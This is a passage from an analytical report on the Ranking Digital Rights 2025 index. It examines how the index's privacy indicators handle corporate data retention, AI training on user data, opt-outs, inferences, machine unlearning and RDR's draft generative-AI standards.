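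Baidu had the third-highest security score, 71. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported in 2024 that keyboard apps from Baidu and other Chinese developers had security flaws. Baidu fixed the most serious ones but left others unresolved, according to Global Voices. These flaws do not directly contradict the score, because RDR assessed Baidu's search engine, cloud storage and discussion forum but not its keyboard. Citizen Lab also found weaknesses in the encryption of Tencent's WeChat, and Tencent did not adopt the changes the group suggested. That finding is closer to a direct test of RDR's scoring, because RDR did assess WeChat.

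The broadest check on the index's findings about data handling comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Its 2024 staff report, *A Look Behind the Screens*, examined nine social media and video companies. Six belong to corporate groups in the RDR Index: Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube, Twitter, TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Amazon, which owns the streaming site Twitch. Unlike RDR, the FTC could legally require companies to answer questions about their internal practices.

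FTC staff found that the companies collected large amounts of data about users and non-users and could keep it indefinitely. Some did not delete all of a user's data when asked. The FTC issued its orders in December 2020, so the findings describe older practices than the 2025 index does. They still support RDR's rule of treating an unstated retention period as indefinite.

Amazon had the lowest data handling score, and there is also evidence that it handled data poorly in practice. In 2023, the FTC and the US Justice Department alleged that the company had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely by default and had not fully honoured parents' deletion requests. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million but denied breaking the law.

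Apple ranked first on privacy, but it agreed to pay $95 million to settle a class action by users who said that Siri had recorded private conversations without being activated. Apple denied wrongdoing, and the settlement does not prove the allegations. No indicator would have revealed such recordings unless Apple had disclosed them in its own documents.

A good defence of RDR's approach is that regulators can enforce a published promise. US law bans companies from deceiving consumers, and the FTC can compare a company's conduct with its written policy. In the Alexa case, the government argued in part that Amazon had broken its repeated assurances to parents that they could delete recordings.

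The same law gives companies a reason to promise less, because a vague policy is harder to break than a precise one and deleting a commitment leaves regulators with less to enforce. The index counters this incentive by lowering a company's score when it removes a clear statement about audits or data retention.

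## What do the indicators and findings show about AI training and inference?

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) began scoring companies on how they train algorithms in 2020, before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed. Its questions therefore cover algorithmic system development in general, meaning the building, training and testing of any such system, whether it ranks videos, suggests the next word of an email or holds a conversation.

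Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) first tested draft questions on eight American and European companies, including Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft. According to *RDR pilot study underscores the need for rights-based standards in targeted advertising*, none of them disclosed how they develop and train their algorithms, or how users can control the use of their information.

### What RDR asks about training

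Two indicators, P1b and P2b, and two elements of P7 deal with training. P1b covers a company's algorithmic system development policies, which Ranking Digital Rights' *P1(b). Access to algorithmic system development policies* defines as documents on how the company develops and tests algorithms, machine learning and automated decision-making. RDR holds these documents to the same standards as privacy policies for accessibility (P1b) and notice of changes (P2b).

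RDR included P1b because companies may train algorithms on people's information without their informed consent. Users need to know this before they decide whether to use a service. But P1b covers only how accessible a policy is. A company that trains on every private message could get full marks if it said so in a clear document one click from its homepage.

Element 7 of indicator P7 requires a company to disclose that it gives users options to control how it uses their information to develop algorithms. Element 8 covers whether the company uses that information for this purpose by default, and a company gets full credit for either answer as long as it is clear. RDR is stricter on targeted advertising, where a company earns credit only if the default is off.

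RDR has since described P7 as stricter than it is. Its consultation document *Call for Feedback* (2023) cited the indicator as an example of RDR's position that companies should not train on personal information without explicit, opt-in consent. Neither element requires such consent. A company that trains on user data by default, says so and offers an opt-out appears to satisfy both.

The two elements also carry little weight. Most services have eight applicable elements in P7. One that got full marks on the other six and disclosed nothing about training would score:

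(6 × 100 + 2 × 0) / 8 = 75

The privacy score averages 23 indicators, so the 25 lost points would lower it by 25 / 23, or about 1.1 points out of 100, if a company disclosed nothing on both elements for all of its services. P1b, which covers publishing accessible policies on algorithm development, and P2b, which covers announcing changes to them, are worth about 4.3 points each. Together, they can add eight times as much to a company's score as telling users whether it trains on their data and letting them refuse.

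### What did RDR find in 2025?

Most companies disclosed nothing on either element. According to the answers Ranking Digital Rights published for P7, 34 of the 43 services in the 2025 Big Tech Edition got no credit on either. The other nine belong to Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Baidu and ByteDance. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft got no credit for any of their combined 15 services.

Alphabet said in its AI principles that it would build its privacy principles into the development and use of AI, but it did not disclose whether Gmail, YouTube or any of its other services in the index use people's information to develop algorithms by default.

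RDR researcher Samantha Ndiwalana looked more closely at virtual assistants and social media, which she considered the heaviest users of algorithms and targeted advertising. She writes in *User data fuels Big Tech's algorithms, and there's no opting out* that two of the four assistants use people's data to develop algorithms by default. She does not name them, but they are almost certainly Alibaba's AliGenie and Amazon's Alexa, the only assistants with full credit on element 8.

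| Assistant | Discloses whether it uses data by default (element 8) | Offers control over that use (element 7) | P7 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AliGenie | Yes | No | 44 |
| Siri | Partial | Partial | 44 |
| Alexa | Yes | Partial | 39 |
| Google Assistant | No disclosure found | No disclosure found | 22 |

Alibaba and Apple have the same P7 score for their voice assistants, even though Alibaba gives AliGenie users no opt-out and Apple gives Siri users some control. Alibaba earned as much credit for being clear about its default as Apple did for two partial answers. Google Assistant is built into more than a billion devices, but Google disclosed nothing about whether users can keep their data out of algorithm development.

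Of the ten social media services, only TikTok clearly disclosed that it uses people's data to develop algorithms by default, and none disclosed a way to control this. TikTok scored 31 on P7 and YouTube scored 19, although their answers on the other seven applicable elements were identical. The 12-point difference comes entirely from TikTok's disclosure, which doesn't limit what it does with the data.

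That openness is still useful, because a TikTok user can decide to post less or leave, and a regulator can ask whether the default is lawful. YouTube's users have less information to act on. But TikTok's higher score does not mean that it trains on less data.

RDR also scores companies on algorithmic transparency, one of its thematic lenses. The average in 2025 was 21 out of 100. Amazon scored 8 and Apple 10, although they were the only companies to get any credit for letting users control the use of their data in training. Meta got no such credit but came fourth with 27. According to RDR, eight of the lens's 11 components come from the governance and freedom of expression categories and cover subjects such as human rights assessments, rules for automated accounts and how platforms rank content.

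Of the four assistants, AliGenie scored highest on algorithmic transparency, and Alexa and Siri tied for last. Ndiwalana links Alibaba's result to a 2022 Chinese regulation that made companies file basic information about influential recommendation algorithms with the government. Alibaba responded by telling users the core principles behind its main algorithms, but it doesn't let them keep their data out of those algorithms.

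### Is there really no way to opt out?

The World Benchmarking Alliance, which ran RDR at the time, announced that tech companies were using the data of billions of people to train AI models, and that nobody could opt out. RDR's own answers on element 7 don't support so broad a claim:

- **Some control:** five services, namely Alexa and Apple's iOS, iMessage, iCloud and Siri
- **No control, according to the company's own disclosure:** one service, AliGenie
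- **No disclosure found:** the remaining 37 services

RDR documented only one refusal to offer an opt-out. For the 37 services whose companies disclosed nothing about an opt-out, one may not exist, or the company may have failed to explain it.

The lack of disclosure is some evidence that companies don't offer an opt-out. RDR's suggested sources for P7 include account settings, privacy dashboards and help centres as well as privacy policies, so researchers would probably have found a prominent one. An option that trained researchers can't find is also of little use to ordinary users. Still, the evidence supports a narrower claim, which Ndiwalana also makes later, that most companies did not disclose whether they give users options to control this use of their information.

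The scores also don't fully support the first half of the announcement. RDR found no disclosure of the default for 34 services, so its results don't show that those services train on user data. Most of them probably do, since recommendations and predictive text depend on algorithms that companies develop using data about how people behave. But an algorithm that learns from clicks which video to show next is very different from a language model trained on private messages, and element 8 doesn't distinguish between them.

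Ndiwalana's clearest example of training without consent, which comes from outside the scores, is a Meta privacy policy change that allowed the company to train AI models on years of user data. The change drew a global backlash in 2024, yet RDR found no disclosure on either training element for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or Messenger.

The claim is further limited by RDR's home-market rule, under which RDR scores Meta on its policies for American users. People in Europe can object to Meta's use of their data for AI training, but that right doesn't count toward Meta's score. Someone in Europe who relied on the headline might not look for the objection form.

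The findings are also old for a fast-moving subject. The 2025 edition assessed policies that were active on August 1, 2024, according to Ranking Digital Rights. It did not cover ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the 14 companies it assessed. Users of these chatbots therefore can't learn from the index whether the makers train on their conversations by default, or how to stop them.

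### Can users see or delete what a company infers?

Users have even less control over inferences than over training. None of the 43 services got any credit on the P7 elements about whether users can prevent or delete inferences, even though clearly stating that they can't would seem to earn credit.

Access to inferences is nearly as rare. Ranking Digital Rights' *P8. Users' access to their own user information* gives Microsoft's LinkedIn full credit for disclosing that users can obtain everything the company has inferred about them. TikTok and VK's social network, VKontakte, got partial credit. Microsoft's other four services got none, nor did any service from Alphabet, Amazon, Apple or Meta. Apple still scored 72 on P8 overall, so a company can score well without telling users anything about access to its inferences.

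RDR has not published results on what chatbots infer from conversations, but a hypothetical case can show how its indicators would apply. Over several weeks, a woman asks an AI assistant about nausea, which cheeses are safe to eat and how parental leave works. She never mentions being pregnant, but the assistant's memory feature saves a note that she is.

RDR's definition of user information includes anything a company infers about a person, so it covers the note. To meet P3b, the company would have to disclose that it infers health information, explain that it does so from conversations, and commit to inferring only what the service needs. For full credit on P8, it would have to disclose that users can obtain such notes. P7 would cover whether she can delete the note or prevent the assistant from making similar guesses.

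If the assistant saved nothing and started suggesting recipes without alcohol because of what she had asked, P3b would arguably still apply, since the company's system would have made a prediction about her. But she would have no record to obtain or delete, so P7 and P8 would offer her little.

P3b's limit on inference would also be hard to apply. A map app has no need to know a user's religion, but a general-purpose assistant answers questions about health, faith, money and relationships, so its maker could argue that almost any inference helps it give a better answer. The company also couldn't easily list everything the assistant might infer. It could write that it "may infer characteristics from your conversations", which would be true, but the woman would learn almost nothing from it. RDR would probably not give full credit for such a vague statement, because under P3b a company should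 disclose all the types of information it infers.

### Why deleting an account may not be enough

If a company has already trained a model on a user's conversations, they may still influence that model after the user closes their account and the company deletes every conversation and note.

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each conversation in the training data may shift many of them slightly, and other people's data shifts the same ones, so the model has no separate file on the woman that the company could find and erase. Deleting the original conversations prevents the company from using them again but doesn't change the parameters.

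It is unclear whether this counts as retention under P6, because the indicator's wording on closed accounts doesn't mention trained models. If a model could reproduce the woman's address, RDR's broad definition of user information might cover that. If her conversations only made the model slightly better at answering questions about cheese, it probably wouldn't. A company could plausibly get full credit for deletion while still using a model trained on her data.

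In 2023, Ranking Digital Rights noted that a company can always remove the influence of a piece of information on a model by taking it out of the training data and retraining the model, but that this may be slow and expensive. Removing such influence is called machine unlearning.

### RDR's standards for generative AI

Ranking Digital Rights' *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI*, published in June 2023, covers unlearning, among other subjects. The standards apply to consumer services that generate text or still images. Many of these services run on a foundation model, a powerful general model that often comes from another company. The service's owner may then extend the model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular task).

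The standards cover user data in more detail than the index does:

- **Consent:** A company should disclose what personal information it used to extend a model, whether it obtained consent, and whether the people concerned were users of the service.
- **Unlearning:** People should be able to remove the influence of their information from the company's extensions, even if they have never used the service. The company may justify delays or exceptions, such as for public figures.
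- **Prompts:** A company should disclose what it collects from the prompts people type and why, and commit to collecting no more than it needs.
- **Control:** Users should be able to obtain their information, delete it, and control how the company collects and processes it.
- **Government access:** A company should disclose when it reports users to the authorities on its own initiative, for example because a prompt reveals a suicide attempt.

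The company should also disclose whether it designed the service to steer people towards certain behaviour, including revealing information about themselves. This matters more for a chatbot than for a search engine, because a chatbot can ask follow-up questions.

RDR then turned some of these standards into draft indicators. It wrote none on prompts or user control because it thought its 58 existing indicators already covered them well enough. That seems optimistic, since a company can get full credit on P7 even if it trains on user data by default.

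The draft indicator on consent, M5, is stricter. One element covers how a company obtained "affirmative consent" from the people whose information it used to extend a model. They must have actively agreed, for example by ticking a box, so leaving a pre-ticked box alone doesn't count. A chatbot company that fine-tunes its model on users' personal conversations by default, but says so plainly and lets users turn this off, would appear to earn full credit on both training elements of P7 but none on this element of M5.

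RDR set a much lower standard for the foundation model itself. Developers train most of these models on huge amounts of text from the public internet, and RDR thought that few developers could obtain consent from everyone whose information was in that text. RDR wanted its standards to be attainable, so a company can get full credit without that consent if the model's developer clearly explains why it could not seek it.

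The draft on unlearning, M6, makes a similar compromise. Redoing an extension usually costs much less than retraining a foundation model, so RDR expects companies to explain how people can promptly remove the influence of their information from extensions. A developer can promise to leave the information out of the foundation model's next version, which it has to train anyway. People would have to wait for that version, and the existing one would not change.

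When Ranking Digital Rights wrote the drafts, European law provided limited support for a right to machine unlearning. According to the organization, the right depended on an interpretation of the right to erasure in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and nobody had yet enforced it.

RDR planned to use the indicators in a Generative AI Accountability Scorecard in the fall of 2023, but it was still asking for comments on the drafts that October. The scorecard probably never appeared. RDR's page on the standards carries a banner about RDR's independence in 2026 but still describes precise indicators as a future plan. The 2025 edition kept its existing indicators and didn't add the drafts either.

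In 2026, Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) announced a generative AI programme meant to examine "transparency, power, and partnerships". In the announcement, RDR did not name any companies it would assess, give a publication date or say whether the programme would use the 2023 drafts.
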